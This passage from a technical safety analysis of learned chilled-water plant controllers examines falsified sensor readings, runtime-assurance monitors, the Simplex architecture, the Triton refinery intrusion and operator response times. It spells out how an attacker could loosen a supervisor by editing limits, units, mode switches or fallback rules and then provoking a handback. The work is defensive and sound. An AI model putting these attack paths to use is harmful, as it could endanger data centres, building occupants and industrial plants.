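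The argument depends on the next reading being genuine. A sensor that is wrong all day produces 288 training steps that all push the forecaster in the same direction. The forecaster also keeps a memory of each sensor's usual value at each time of day, and each new reading counts for half of the updated value. Ali and colleagues write that a corrupt reading does not change this memory. That is true of missing readings, but under the published update rule, a false reading that passes as genuine should change it. After three days of a constant offset, the remembered values would be off by seven-eighths of that offset.

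The valve controller learns every night. As a separate safeguard, training penalises each new version for departing from the actions of the version in use. Each replacement becomes the new reference, so the penalty limits how far the controller can drift in one night but not over a month. Tests on data from Sundays kept out of training help only if the sensor was accurate on those days.

In an older simulation study, *On Deep Reinforcement Learning Security for Industrial Internet of Things*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021) examined attacks on a learned industrial controller during and after training, with an attacker who could observe how the controlled system behaved. The attacks became more successful as the control model became more accurate. The 2 °F episode suggests one way this can happen. Networks that had learned the relationship between the two sensors less accurately would have left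 the chillers at 45 °F and saved less energy, but they would also have been harder to manipulate.

### Experiments with false readings

The most direct experiments on learned building and power controllers also date from 2021, and all of them are simulations. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) simulates a one-zone and a four-zone building in August weather in Riverside, California. A learned controller chose the airflow every 15 minutes to keep rooms between 19 and 24 °C. In some runs, each one-minute temperature reading had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random value between 10 and 40 °C.

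Without false readings, the violation rate, a measure of how often the temperature was outside the band, was between 0 and 1.4 percent in the four zones. It rose to between 1.7 and 9.3 percent when one reading in ten was false, and to between 36 and 60 percent when eight in ten were false. In the last case, energy costs fell by 27 percent, apparently because the controller cooled less, so an owner who judged it by the energy bill would have thought it was improving.

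Xu and colleagues then added two networks in front of the controller. One predicted the indoor temperature from past readings, and the other chose between that prediction and the sensor reading. When 80 percent of readings were false, no zone's violation rate exceeded 4.1 percent, but energy costs were about a quarter higher than without false readings. The protection was weaker when false readings came in runs. When the runs lasted five minutes, one zone had a violation rate of 18 percent, compared with 43 percent for the unprotected controller.

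These tests provide little evidence about the 2 °F case. Many of the false values were wildly implausible, and none lasted longer than five minutes at a time. A predictor that works from past readings would soon include a steady offset in its predictions, so choosing the prediction over the sensor reading would leave a similar error.

Small, deliberate errors can do more harm than random ones of the same size. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021) simulated voltage control on power grids and changed the controllers' measurements by up to 5 percent. They scored the controllers with penalties for energy losses, overloaded lines and voltage violations. On a standard test grid with 39 connection points, the score of one learned controller fell from −1.42 with accurate data to −2.22 with random errors and −8.21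 with errors chosen to distort its actions. The score of a predictive controller with an approximate model of the grid fell from −1.41 to −1.55 and −2.44 under the same conditions.

The learned controller's score varied widely across the 200 tests, with a standard deviation of 6.1 under the deliberate errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The direction of the gap is plausible because the predictive controller's model ties its actions to the physics of the grid. The learned controllers had no explicit limits and were only penalized during training, unlike BCOOLER, which has a filter. The comparison therefore applies more to learned controllers without a supervising safety layer than to the example plant's arrangement.

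False data can also degrade predictive control. *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) tested controllers on a digital model of a building with a single chiller. Over 24 simulated hours, the controller had to match its power use to a target from the electricity grid while keeping room temperatures stable. An ordinary predictive controller did this perfectly with accurate data but missed the power target by a wide margin with false data. The proposed controller, designed for false data that appear with a limited probability, reduced the tracking error by more than 25.4 percent compared with an earlier resilient design. Errors in power use matter less for safety than errors in water temperature.

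There still appears to be no published experiment in which a learned chiller-plant controller runs for days on a reading that is consistently wrong but plausible. The case for taking this scenario seriously rests on a version of it that occurred by accident in the trial, and on the mathematics of when a supervisor can distinguish a true reading from a false one.

### How many sensors a supervisor needs

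With a single main sensor, the supervisor has nothing to compare the reading with. With a second sensor in the same pipe, it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is false. If one reads 45 °F and the other 47 °F, either could be false. If a third sensor also reads 47 °F and at most one sensor is false, the 45 °F reading is false, because water at 45 °F would require two false sensors.

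If someone may have falsified up to $s$ sensors and nobody knows which, the supervisor can still work out the plant's true state if the plant stays observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed. A plant is observable if its sensor readings over time, combined with a model of how it behaves, determine its state.

The state can be recovered despite up to $s$ falsified sensors if it can still be determined after removing any $2s$ sensors. Two different states can fit the same readings if each has its own set of at most $s$ sensors that could be falsified. Together these sets contain at most $2s$ sensors, and every sensor outside them must agree with both states. If those remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. For identical sensors in one pipe, correcting $s$ false readings takes $2s+1$ sensors, so three can correct one false reading and five can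 correct two. Detecting that something is wrong takes $s+1$.

The chillers' own temperature sensors can help the supervisor detect a false reading, but not identify which reading is false. With three chillers running, the plant has four sensors, one for each chiller's water stream and a main sensor for their mixture. If the flows are known, any three sensors determine all the temperatures, so the supervisor can detect one false reading. It cannot tell which reading is false because, after removing two sensors, it cannot determine the mixture's temperature. The same is true for any number of running chillers, since each adds one sensor and one unknown temperature.

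The value of $s$ also depends on how the sensors are connected. Three sensors whose readings pass through the same networked controller give no protection against an intruder in that controller, who can change all three at once. How many sensors to add, and where, depends on the other safeguards.

### When the switching condition can be evaluated

The supervisor needs to know only whether the plant's state has crossed the line at which it should hand back control, not the full state. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026) analysed this question for learned controllers in mobile phone networks. The architecture is the same as in the example plant: a learned controller, a trusted fallback, and a monitor that switches between them. According to Al-Eryani, earlier guarantees for such designs assumed that the monitor's measurements were accurate or had only random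 errors with a known rate.

The main result concerns a monitor that interrupts the learned controller only when the actual state has crossed the trigger line. With noise-free measurements, such a monitor keeps the system safe against $q$ false channels if and only if the quantity that defines safety stays observable after any $2q$ channels are removed. If this condition fails, a safe and an unsafe trajectory can produce identical measurements, and no detector can distinguish them, however much computing power it has. The proof assumes a linear system with a known model, a fixed set of false channels, and a learned controller able to steer the system in the hidden direction.

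The simulated network had six cells in a ring and eight measurement channels. Six channels carried data from users' phones, which an attacker might influence, and two carried counts made inside the base stations. The network tolerated one false channel if safety depended on the load in every cell, two if it depended on only one cell's load, and three if it depended on only the total load. Defining precisely what must stay safe can therefore reduce the need for extra sensors. In the example plant, hazard H-1 depends only on the supply temperature, so the supervisor does not need to reconstruct the state of every tower and pump.

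Channels that the attacker cannot change help even more. With three trusted counters in the simulated network, the trusted channels alone determined the state, so the monitor could tolerate six false channels instead of two. Those six were all the channels from the phones. In the example plant, one supply sensor wired directly to the supervisor, beyond an intruder's reach, would therefore help more than several sensors on the shared network.

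Al-Eryani also simulated five monitors under the same attack. The system was safe as long as its largest load deviation stayed below 1.

| Monitor | Largest deviation | Stayed safe | Switched to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts one possible state, chosen by the attacker | 52.9 | No | Never |
| Ordinary least-squares estimate | 0.770 | Yes | Step 14 |
| Switches whenever the state is ambiguous | 0.228 | Yes | Step 5 |
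| Switches when the worst possible state crosses the line | 0.580 | Yes | Step 13 |
| Same, but uses the state from the start of its observation window | 18.5 | No | Step 18 |

The system stayed safe under this attack with the ordinary estimate, so a monitor without the guarantee does not always fail. The last two rows differ only in whether the monitor updated its estimate to the present, so stale data alone was enough to lose safety. A supervisor in the example plant that uses readings several cycles old would have the same weakness.

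Considering the worst possible state keeps the system safe even if the observability condition fails, but it reduces availability, because an attacker who can push the state to the trigger line can force the fallback at will. Measurement noise reduces availability further. Suppose the example plant has three supply sensors, each accurate to within 0.5 °F, and an attacker has falsified one. If the water is at 44 °F, an intact sensor may read 44.5 °F, and the attacker can set the falsified one to a reading consistent with 45 °F, so the supervisor cannot rule out 45 °F. To avoid needless handbacks with a 45 °F trigger, the policy has to keep the true temperature at or below 44 °F.

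### Filters that allow for every plausible state

A supervisor can also correct commands instead of switching controllers, as the aircraft filter studied by Hobbs and colleagues does. Researchers have begun to design filters of this kind that allow for falsified sensor readings. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*. For every way of leaving out $s$ sensors, it estimates the state from the recent readings of the rest. It then discards any estimate that does not fit the readings and the model. From the commands that are safe for every remaining estimate, it chooses the one closest to the controller's own.

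If the system stays observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed, the list of possible states contains only the true state, apart from a small error when the model is inexact. If this holds only for any $s$ sensors, the list may contain several states. The guarantee then holds only as long as some command is safe for all of them, which is hard to verify in advance. The attacker in this analysis may know everything about the system, including the defence, but can falsify at most $s$ sensors and cannot change which ones.

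The test simulated a vehicle with five sensors. Any three could determine its position and heading as long as it kept moving and did not travel exactly along one of the axes. Two sensors gave false readings, and the controller steered using only those two. Without the filter, the controller's data showed the vehicle following its planned path while it was actually leaving the permitted band, which extended 3 units to each side of a line. With the filter, which had access to all five sensors, the vehicle stayed inside the band. Since only three sensors were accurate, this was the weaker case, in which the guarantee depends on a safe command being available at every step.

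In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested a related design on a drone with duplicate readings of position and speed. They falsified one position reading in four ways: a constant value, added noise, a scaled value and a constant shift. An ordinary safety filter, which relied on the readings it received, let the drone leave its permitted area in two of the four cases in simulation and three of the four in flight. The shift was 0.5 units in simulation and 1.5 in flight, which probably explains the extra failure. The secure filter brought the drone back inside in every case where it had left.

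In the flight tests, the duplicate readings were exact copies of the readings from one set of sensors, and the team falsified one copy in software. The tests show that the filter can run on a real drone and handle a false copy, but not how it would perform with two separate sensors that drift apart on their own, as in the chilled-water trial.

When no command was safe for every plausible state, the drone's controller ordered zero speed. A chilled-water plant cannot safely respond by stopping, because the water warms when the chillers stop. The nearest equivalent is to assume the warmer of two conflicting readings is correct and lower the setpoints, down to 40 °F if necessary. That is still 8 °F above freezing, and the colder water protects the server room as long as the chillers have enough capacity.

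In the trial's episode, such a rule would have used the chillers' reading of 47 °F as the water temperature and lowered the setpoint to 45 °F. The main sensor would then have read 43 °F. If that sensor was accurate, as Luo and colleagues believed, the plant would have lost the savings the policy had found.

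## Tracing a manipulated supervisor to unsafe setpoints

The defences against false readings are programs that use stored numbers, so an attacker who can change those numbers does not need to falsify a sensor. In the example plant, the supervisor depends on its limits, the record of which sensor and unit each limit refers to, the tolerance it allows before acting, the switch that assigns control, and the rule-based controller that takes over after a handback.

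An error in any of these can loosen the supervisor and let an unsafe setpoint through. It can also make the supervisor too strict, or give it false readings, so that the plant hands control back to a rule-based controller when nothing is wrong. That controller may be badly tuned, altered or acting on the same false readings.

### Wrong limits, units and sensor assignments

The example plant stores the 45 °F limit on supply water in both the policy's filter and the supervisor. Suppose every sensor is accurate, and someone changes the limit to 50 °F on a day when warmer water saves energy.

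| Copy changed to 50 °F | Highest setpoint the policy proposes | Supply water | First sign of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's only | 50 °F | Above 45 °F until the handback | The handback, after five minutes |
| Supervisor's only | 45 °F | 45 °F | None until the policy fails |
| Both | 50 °F | 50 °F | A reading above the original limit |

Raising only the supervisor's copy of the limit changes no setpoint, because the policy's filter still holds the water at 45 °F. The plant runs normally without the supervisor's protection, so normal operation is not evidence that the supervisor's limit is correct.

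If both copies are wrong, the policy soon uses the extra room. The formula for the highest water temperature under a false reading then becomes

$$T_{\max}=\min(L+d,\;R),$$

where $L$ is the limit in both copies, $d$ is again the main sensor's error, and $R$ is the top of the setpoint range. Raising $L$ by 2 °F therefore warms the water as much as a sensor that reads 2 °F low. The difference is that the screen shows the true temperature, so an operator who remembers the old limit can spot the problem. The range limit is worth changing too. If someone raises $R$ from 52 to 60 °F, a sensor that reads 9 °F low allows water at 54 °F instead of 52 °F.

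A limit can also be too strict. If the supervisor's copy of the limit drops to 43 °F, the policy keeps steering towards 45 °F, and the supervisor hands control back soon after each restart.

A unit error can disable one check and overtighten another. Suppose the supervisor receives the supply temperature in Celsius but compares it with limits in Fahrenheit. Water at 45 °F then reads as 7, far below the upper limit, so the supervisor does not hand back control when the water is too warm. To prevent freezing, the supervisor also rejects proposals to cool water that is already near 40 °F. Because 7 is below 40, it rejects every proposal for colder water but still accepts proposals for warmer water. When the load rises, the plant keeps its old settings until something else, such as a cap on consecutive rejections, ends the deadlock. If the limit is in Celsius and the reading in Fahrenheit, the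 supervisor hands back control every time someone turns the policy on.

Assigning a limit to the wrong sensor can be just as serious. The policy sets the temperature of each of the three chillers separately, between 40 and 52 °F. If both copies of the 45 °F limit refer to chiller 1's sensor instead of the common-pipe sensor, the policy can hold chiller 1 at 45 °F and let the other two rise to 52 °F. With equal flows, the mixture is at (45 + 52 + 52)/3 = 49.7 °F, and neither layer detects a violation.

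### How long the supervisor waits

The length of the supervisor's five-minute wait determines whether a handback comes in time. Suppose the plant is $D$ tons short of cooling when the water passes 45 °F, and the rule-based controller can deliver $S$ tons more than the load once it takes over. If the supervisor waits $t$ minutes, the water stays above the limit for

$$t\Big(1+\frac{D}{S}\Big)$$

minutes, because it cools again at a rate proportional to $S$ after warming at a rate proportional to $D$. The server room tolerates fifteen minutes. With a five-minute wait and a shortage of 50 tons, the rule-based controller needs a surplus of at least 25 tons. With a ten-minute wait it needs 100 tons, and with a fifteen-minute wait no surplus is enough. Chillers also take some minutes to start, so the real requirement is higher. On a hot afternoon the plant may have no surplus at all.

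If the supervisor ignores the first 2 °F above the 45 °F limit, the water can stay at 47 °F indefinitely.

Removing the tolerance produces needless handbacks. The policy keeps its predicted peak at least one standard deviation below the limit. If the true peaks scattered around the predictions with that same standard deviation, independently at each decision, a policy running at its margin would exceed 45 °F in about 16 percent of decisions. A supervisor with no tolerance would then hand back control after about half an hour on average.

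### The switch and the command program

The supervisor applies some checks only while the policy is in control, such as the limit on how far a setpoint may move in one step. If its recorded mode shows the rule-based controller in charge while the policy is still sending settings, it stops applying those checks. A chiller's setpoint could then jump from 45 to 52 °F in one decision. The supervisor also would not order a handback to the rule-based controller, because its records show that one has already happened.

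In the reverse case, the record still shows the policy in control after the rules have taken over. When the water gets warm, the supervisor hands control back to the rules, which changes nothing because they already have it. Someone who can turn the switch back on can also bypass the latch, the rule that keeps the policy off until a person restarts it. The policy can then return before anyone has found the original fault.

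Another program turns the settings the supervisor accepts into equipment commands. Luo and colleagues report that engineers changed this program several times during the trial to improve it, but even an improvement can cause trouble. Suppose the policy has learned to set the chillers to 47 °F to make up for the 2 °F calibration difference. If an engineer then adds a 2 °F correction to the command program, the chillers receive 49 °F, although the supervisor checked 47 °F, which was safe. The error shows up in the main sensor's reading of 47 °F, but a change that lowered the pump pressure and left the water cold would not.

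### Mistakes in the trial that nobody intended

Getting the trial's 83 limits right was hard even without an attacker. Luo and colleagues report that the facility managers had never had to write limits down so rigorously, and that some limits depended on values the managers picked themselves. The team found limits that conflicted, limits that blocked routine actions, limits so tight that both controllers broke them, and sensors in the wrong units.

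Every wrong limit reported in the trial was too tight. The trial is good evidence that skilled people write wrong limits, but because loose limits cause no symptoms, it gives no estimate of how many go unnoticed.

### When the fallback is the weak part

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from six other countries, advises plant owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. This advice is sound if someone keeps the older controller fit to run. In the trial by Luo and colleagues, engineers tuned the older controller's rules beforehand and used them every other day. At a plant where the policy has run for two years, engineers may not have updated the rules since they last needed them.

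Meanwhile, chillers lose capacity over months and years as scale and dirt build up. A policy that retrains daily can adapt to this, but a fixed rule cannot. Suppose the rules start a second chiller when the load passes 400 tons, which one clean chiller can carry. If dirt has cut that chiller's capacity to 350 tons, a load just under 400 leaves the plant nearly 50 tons short. The water then warms by about 3.6 °F an hour, as fast as after the wrong chiller stop. Someone could cause the same shortage in a clean plant by raising the threshold to 450 tons.

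False readings can still affect the plant after the handback. For example, a load reading that is too low keeps the second chiller off under either controller. The handback is the supervisor's strongest response, so only the operator is then left to notice the error.

An attacker therefore gains most by altering the rules, which has no effect while the policy is running, and then provoking a handback. The two steps may be months apart, and staff investigating the warm water would probably start with the policy.

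### The Triton intrusion

The clearest precedent for an attack on a protective layer is from 2017, when intruders reached the safety instrumented system of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reports that they had entered the company's network by May. On 2 June the malware, known as Triton, accidentally shut down one safety controller and halted the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery after seven days. The intruders kept their access for two more months. On 4 August six safety controllers shut the plant down again for ten days, losing it about $938,000 in revenue.

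The attack failed by luck. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, and the controllers detected it and moved the plant to a safe state. The malware was designed to give the intruders complete remote control of the safety system. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that the conspirators meant the system to act unsafely "while appearing to be operating normally". The FBI also attributes the malware to a Russian government research institute.

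Triton shows both directions of failure. The intruders apparently wanted to loosen the protective layer, which would have shown only when the process needed protection. Instead, they caused forced shutdowns. The first shutdown was the best chance to catch them, but one of the responders told CyberScoop that the June investigation covered mechanics and engineering, not cybersecurity.

Control Global's *Anatomy of a cyber-attack and successful recovery* reports that the safety system's key switch had also been left in "program" mode, which permits changes to the system's logic. The FBI now recommends an alarm on operators' screens whenever a safety controller's key is in that position.

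Triton is a single case and involved no learned policy. It shows that capable intruders will attack the layer that protects a process, but gives little evidence of how often they will.

### Whether forced handbacks are a loss

At Petro Rabigh, the only damage was the forced shutdowns, which a chemical site would already count as lost production. In the example plant, the cooling keeps running after a handback. The direct loss is the energy the policy would have saved, which the owner did not list as a loss.

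Repeated handbacks do more harm than that. If the plant takes up to two hours to settle after each changeover, as Luo and colleagues allowed for, one forced handback and one restart a day could leave it unsettled for four hours in every 24. Staff would also get used to handbacks without a cause, and might stop investigating them or ask for a wider tolerance. CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety for controllers that plan with learned models, recommends reporting false alarms and successful recoveries alongside performance, because frequent unnecessary stops do not solve the problem.

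Counting every handback as a loss would be a mistake, though. The easiest way to reduce such a loss is to make the supervisor more lenient, which is what an attacker who wants warm water would like. A better solution is to treat a pattern of them as a hazard that leads to L-4, the loss of trust in the plant:

- H-7: The plant hands control back repeatedly for reasons that staff have not established (L-4)

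Inverting this gives a constraint that staff must establish the cause of every handback. Engineers would technically have met it after the June 2017 shutdown, because they named a cause. The constraint should therefore also require staff to rule out tampering before they accept a mechanical explanation.

### A supervisor inside the building's control system

Petro Rabigh's safety system was separate, single-purpose equipment. A cooling plant's supervisor usually shares sensors, valves and pumps with the building management system, and anyone who can maintain the building's ordinary programs can probably edit the supervisor too.

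The FBI advises owners to keep safety systems on isolated networks and to connect their engineering workstations to nothing else. A supervisor that has to accept new settings every five minutes, perhaps from a vendor's cloud, cannot be isolated this way. Building systems are also less secure to begin with. Almost 90 percent of data centers' building management systems use protocols without encryption or authentication, according to figures from the security company Claroty reported by Antipov (2026) in *Не нужно ломать сервер — хватит системы охлаждения. Найдено слабое место дата-центров*. Claroty sells protection for such systems, so its figure may be too high.

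Attackers are already changing temperatures on simpler cooling equipment. *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (gHale, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026, supermarket chains in at least seven European countries had their refrigerators and freezers attacked for the second time in a month. *US Agencies Urge Organizations to Harden Refrigeration Controllers* (Arghire, 2026) reports that European blood banks were also targeted. *Refrigeration under cyber attack* (Climate Control News, 2026) quotes a CISA and FBI warning that such attacks could cause fire hazards and lost stock. The intruders needed access only to a stored temperature, and a supervisor's limit is stored as a temperature too.

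Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, argues that the controller should never be the last protection layer and that AI must have no means of changing trip settings or bypassing safeguards. The example plant's supervisor is part of the control system, so by this standard the plant has no protection layer against warm water. Each chiller's built-in protection prevents the machine from freezing or overloading, but it would not stop the server room from overheating. Koelemij writes about high-hazard processes, where the case for a separate protection system is strongest, and the owner of a campus plant could reasonably decide not to pay for one.

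### The Simplex argument

Defenders of learned controllers often say that a simple layer of rules makes an untrusted policy acceptable. The Simplex architecture is the serious form of this claim. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" and describes it as a way to keep one algorithm's safety while gaining another's features.

For example, a fast sorting program may contain bugs, but another program can check whether its output is in order and, if it isn't, sort the list again with a slow method proved correct. The result is always sorted, even if the fast program is wrong.

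In a physical plant, the fast program becomes an unverified controller, the check becomes a monitor with a switch, and the slow method becomes a verified backup controller. The backup can perform worse than the controller it replaces because, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it only has to be simple and verified enough to keep or restore safety. This design suits learned policies because nobody has to verify neural networks that change every day.

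Unlike a program checking a sorted list, which has the whole list, a supervisor checking a measured limit has only its sensors' readings.

The timing of the switch to the backup controller also matters, because a plant can't undo an unsafe state as quickly as a computer can redo a calculation. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which meet all the limits, from recoverable ones, from which the backup can keep the system within the limits for good. The switch has to happen while the state is still recoverable. Al-Eryani calls confusing the two a common error, because a monitor that waits until the plant reaches the edge of the admissible region may switch too late for the backup to keep it within the limits.

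A common remedy is to switch early, leaving a margin equal to the furthest the state could move before the next check. If all cooling stopped in the example plant at a load of 500 tons, the water would warm by 3 °F in five minutes. Even if the backup could hold any temperature up to 45 °F, a supervisor that checked every five minutes would have to switch at 42 °F. If it checked every minute, it could wait until 44.4 °F. The safe switching point therefore depends on the interval between checks, which an intruder could also change.

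### Which assumptions an attacker can break

| Simplex assumption | Basis in the example plant | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's readings are true | One main temperature sensor, shared by four controllers | A false reading that reaches the supervisor |
| The checks are correct and run in every cycle | Stored limits and a program in the building management system | An edited limit, or a program that stops |
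| The switch takes effect | The recorded mode and the command program | A wrong mode or an altered command program |
| The backup is verified | Rules that engineers have tuned but never proved safe | An edited threshold, or years of neglect |
| The backup can still recover the plant | Spare chiller capacity | A handback timed for a hot afternoon |
| The backup has more authority than the policy | Nothing, since both choose the same settings under the same two-hour rule | The design itself |

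The backup can fail even without an attacker. In the trial, the rule-based controller broke the limits about as often as the policy did, so it was competent but not verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes another approach, which makes no assumption about the backup's safety. In practice, the monitor would have to determine during operation whether the backup could keep the plant safe given its current state. That requires a good model of the plant, and Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of theirs.

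The authority problem is easier to solve. Al-Eryani requires the backup to have more control over the system than the policy, because otherwise the backup may be unable to undo the policy's actions. Allowing only the rule-based controller to use the early restart after a wrong chiller stop would give it some of that extra control.

The safety guarantee requires the checks to run every time, and *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that it is void if an operating-system fault crashes the monitor or the backup. Putting both on the same server as the policy exposes them to the policy's faults and to anyone who breaks into that server. *S3A* (2012), a version of Simplex designed for security, runs them on a dedicated processing unit and also monitors the computer system for signs of intrusion. It cites Stuxnet, the malware that reprogrammed industrial controllers, as proof that an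 attacker can compromise even a fully trusted controller. But S3A assumes that trusted engineers make updates on site, which is not true of a plant whose vendor maintains the software remotely. Al-Eryani's proof is similarly limited because it covers false measurements but excludes an attacker who alters the infrastructure.

The claim about simple rules therefore holds against an attacker who controls the policy completely but nothing else. That attacker can send only settings that the supervisor accepts, and the supervisor will take control if the water stays too warm. Even then, the supervisor protects only against the hazards its checks describe, so low pump pressure with 44 °F water would still get through. The rules add little against someone who can edit the building management system, because that attacker can change the rules, the switch and the fallback together.

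The argument also depends on the supervisor being simple. A supervisor that enforced all 83 of the trial's limits, including bounds that vary with other readings, would be hard to implement correctly and verify. One with a few fixed limits on supply temperature and water flow would be closer to Sha's idea, and the policy's own filter could handle the remaining limits.

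## Judging whether the operator can intervene in time

When the supervisor fails, or someone has altered it, the operator is the last controller who can take the policy off the plant. In the table of unsafe commands, U-11 is the case where the operator leaves the policy on although supply water is above 45 °F and no automatic handback has happened. To intervene, the operator needs feedback, a working switch and enough time. An owner can estimate how much time the plant allows.

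### The time budget

The operator has to notice a problem, work out what is wrong and act. The plant then has to respond before the hazard arrives:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{act}}+t_{\text{respond}}<t_{\text{hazard}}.$$

For warm water in the example plant's server room, the clock starts when the supply passes 45 °F, and $t_{\text{hazard}}$ is fifteen minutes. The operator's delay costs the plant as much as the supervisor's wait does: each minute takes $D/S$ minutes to undo, where $D$ is the shortage of cooling and $S$ is the rule-based controller's surplus after a handback. The condition becomes

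$$(t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{diagnose}}+t_{\text{act}})\Big(1+\frac{D}{S}\Big)<t_{\text{hazard}}.$$

The table gives the longest delay the plant can absorb when it is 50 tons short. The middle column assumes the operator does nothing until the supervisor's five-minute wait ends.

| Spare cooling after the handback | Server room (15 minutes) | Server room, after waiting for the supervisor | Lecture hall (2 hours) |
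|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tons | 5 min | 0 min | 40 min |
| 50 tons | 7.5 min | 2.5 min | 60 min |
| 100 tons | 10 min | 5 min | 80 min |

An operator who trusts the supervisor has little reason to step in during those five minutes. With 50 tons to spare, the operator then has two and a half minutes to notice that no handback has happened, decide whether the sensor or the plant is wrong, and turn the policy off. Chillers that take several minutes to start would also use up that time. If only the lecture hall were at stake, the operator would have time to walk to the pipe and read a thermometer.

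An earlier warning would help more than a faster operator response. An alarm at 44 °F would add about 17 minutes when the plant is 50 tons short. But the policy saves energy by holding the water close to 45 °F, so this alarm would sound for much of the day. An alarm that compares the load with the capacity of the running chillers would avoid this. In the earlier example of a wrong chiller stop, it would sound 33 minutes before the water reached the limit.

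Vendors also offer software that predicts abnormal events. Honeywell says early pilots of one control-room product did so 5 to 10 minutes before the alarms, according to Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward autonomous control rooms*. In the example with 50 tons to spare, such a warning would give the operator 12.5 to 17.5 minutes instead of 7.5. The 5-to-10-minute figure is Honeywell's own, and a predictor that relies on a falsified sensor might give no warning.

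### Data halls and liquid-cooled racks

A data hall that loses cooling completely heats up much faster than a plant that is 50 tons short. The larger server room in the Chinese trial by Zhan and colleagues had a load of about 620 kW. If it held 2,000 cubic metres of air (an invented figure) and the air absorbed all the heat, the room would warm by 1 °C every four seconds. In practice, servers, racks and walls absorb much of the heat, and survey slides from Uptime Institute (2023) put the tolerable length of a cooling failure at minutes rather than seconds. That time may be getting shorter. Schneider Electric, which sells cooling equipment, lists denser racks, warmer supply temperatures and enclosed aisles among the trends that can speed up heating.

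Liquid-cooled racks allow even less time. Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia measured this time in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (2017), using a rack of 14 servers whose processors had liquid-filled cold plates. They stopped both pumps that circulate coolant through the rack and recorded how long the processors ran before throttling (slowing themselves down to avoid overheating). The times are for their most powerful servers, which had 160-watt processors.

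| Processor load | Coolant at 20 °C | Coolant at 45 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 34 s | 23 s |
| 25 percent | 82 s | 56 s |
| Idle | 353 s | 305 s |

In one study, servers with 80-watt processors did not throttle when cooling stopped for one minute. But ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, notes in a call for research that today's servers run at significantly higher power than those in the study, so they may throttle sooner.

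No operator can notice, diagnose and act within 23 seconds. The example plant's policy and supervisor are also too slow, because each can take five minutes to act. Protection against a stopped pump has to come from a spare pump that starts automatically, or from a range limit such as the one in the trial by Luo and colleagues, which kept at least one chilled-water pump running.

Warm water is less dangerous to these racks than stopped pumps. The servers ran at full load on 45 °C coolant until the pumps stopped, while the example plant's limit is 45 °F (7.2 °C). A learned policy for a chiller plant controls the building's water, which the experiment left running, rather than the rack's pumps. If the policy supplied too little of that water, the rack's coolant would keep moving and warm more gradually, so 23 seconds is close to a worst case for such a mistake. The warming would still be quick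 by a control room's standards. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, by the engineering consultancy Cundall, warns that water temperatures in high-density sites rise within seconds of an interruption.

### Chemical processes

Chemical units vary, but many leave the operator more time. Valve adjustments at the butadiene column in Yokkaichi used to be about 15 minutes apart, which suggests that the level could drift for that long without harm. In a simulated formaldehyde plant described below, operators have 18 minutes after a cooling-water fault to keep a reactor from overheating.

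If shutting down makes the process safe within seconds, nearly all the available time can go to detection and diagnosis. The operator of a cooling plant instead has to restore cooling, which takes up part of the available time after the decision.

Sometimes people have to act outside the control room. The operator in the formaldehyde simulator cannot repair the cooling fault and has to hold the reactor's temperature down until a colleague in the plant fixes it. Microsoft's staff in Sydney had to climb to the roofs to restart chillers. In both cases $t_{\text{act}}$ includes the time it takes to reach the equipment, so an owner who measures only how quickly someone can click a button will underestimate it.

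### Why an override can exist and still fail

The inequality assumes that detection begins when the water gets warm. If the main sensor reads 2 °F low, the operator's screen shows 45 °F while the water is at 47 °F, and the operator doesn't know that response time is passing. The first sign may be a call from the server room, by which time most of the fifteen minutes may be gone. Only a measurement that reaches the operator by another route would shorten $t_{\text{detect}}$ in this case.

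Even with accurate readings, the operator has to tell a bad setpoint from a good but unfamiliar one. Luo and colleagues found that their policy's choices often differed significantly from the rule-based controller's. The rules held the condenser water at a fixed setpoint, while the policy on average chose a lower one under similar conditions. This made the cooling towers work harder and the chillers work less, and the plant as a whole used less power. An operator who stopped the policy because it departed from the rules would have lost those savings.

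The policy's exploration adds about 14 experimental decisions a day, or roughly 5,000 a year. If each looked odd and tampering caused one unsafe setpoint a year, an operator would have to investigate about 5,000 harmless decisions to find it. Staff could reasonably stop investigating at that rate, which would help an attacker.

Long periods of watching also make people worse at stepping in. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) summarises this out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have only been monitoring automation may struggle to find the cause of a failure and choose the right action. CISA and its partner agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

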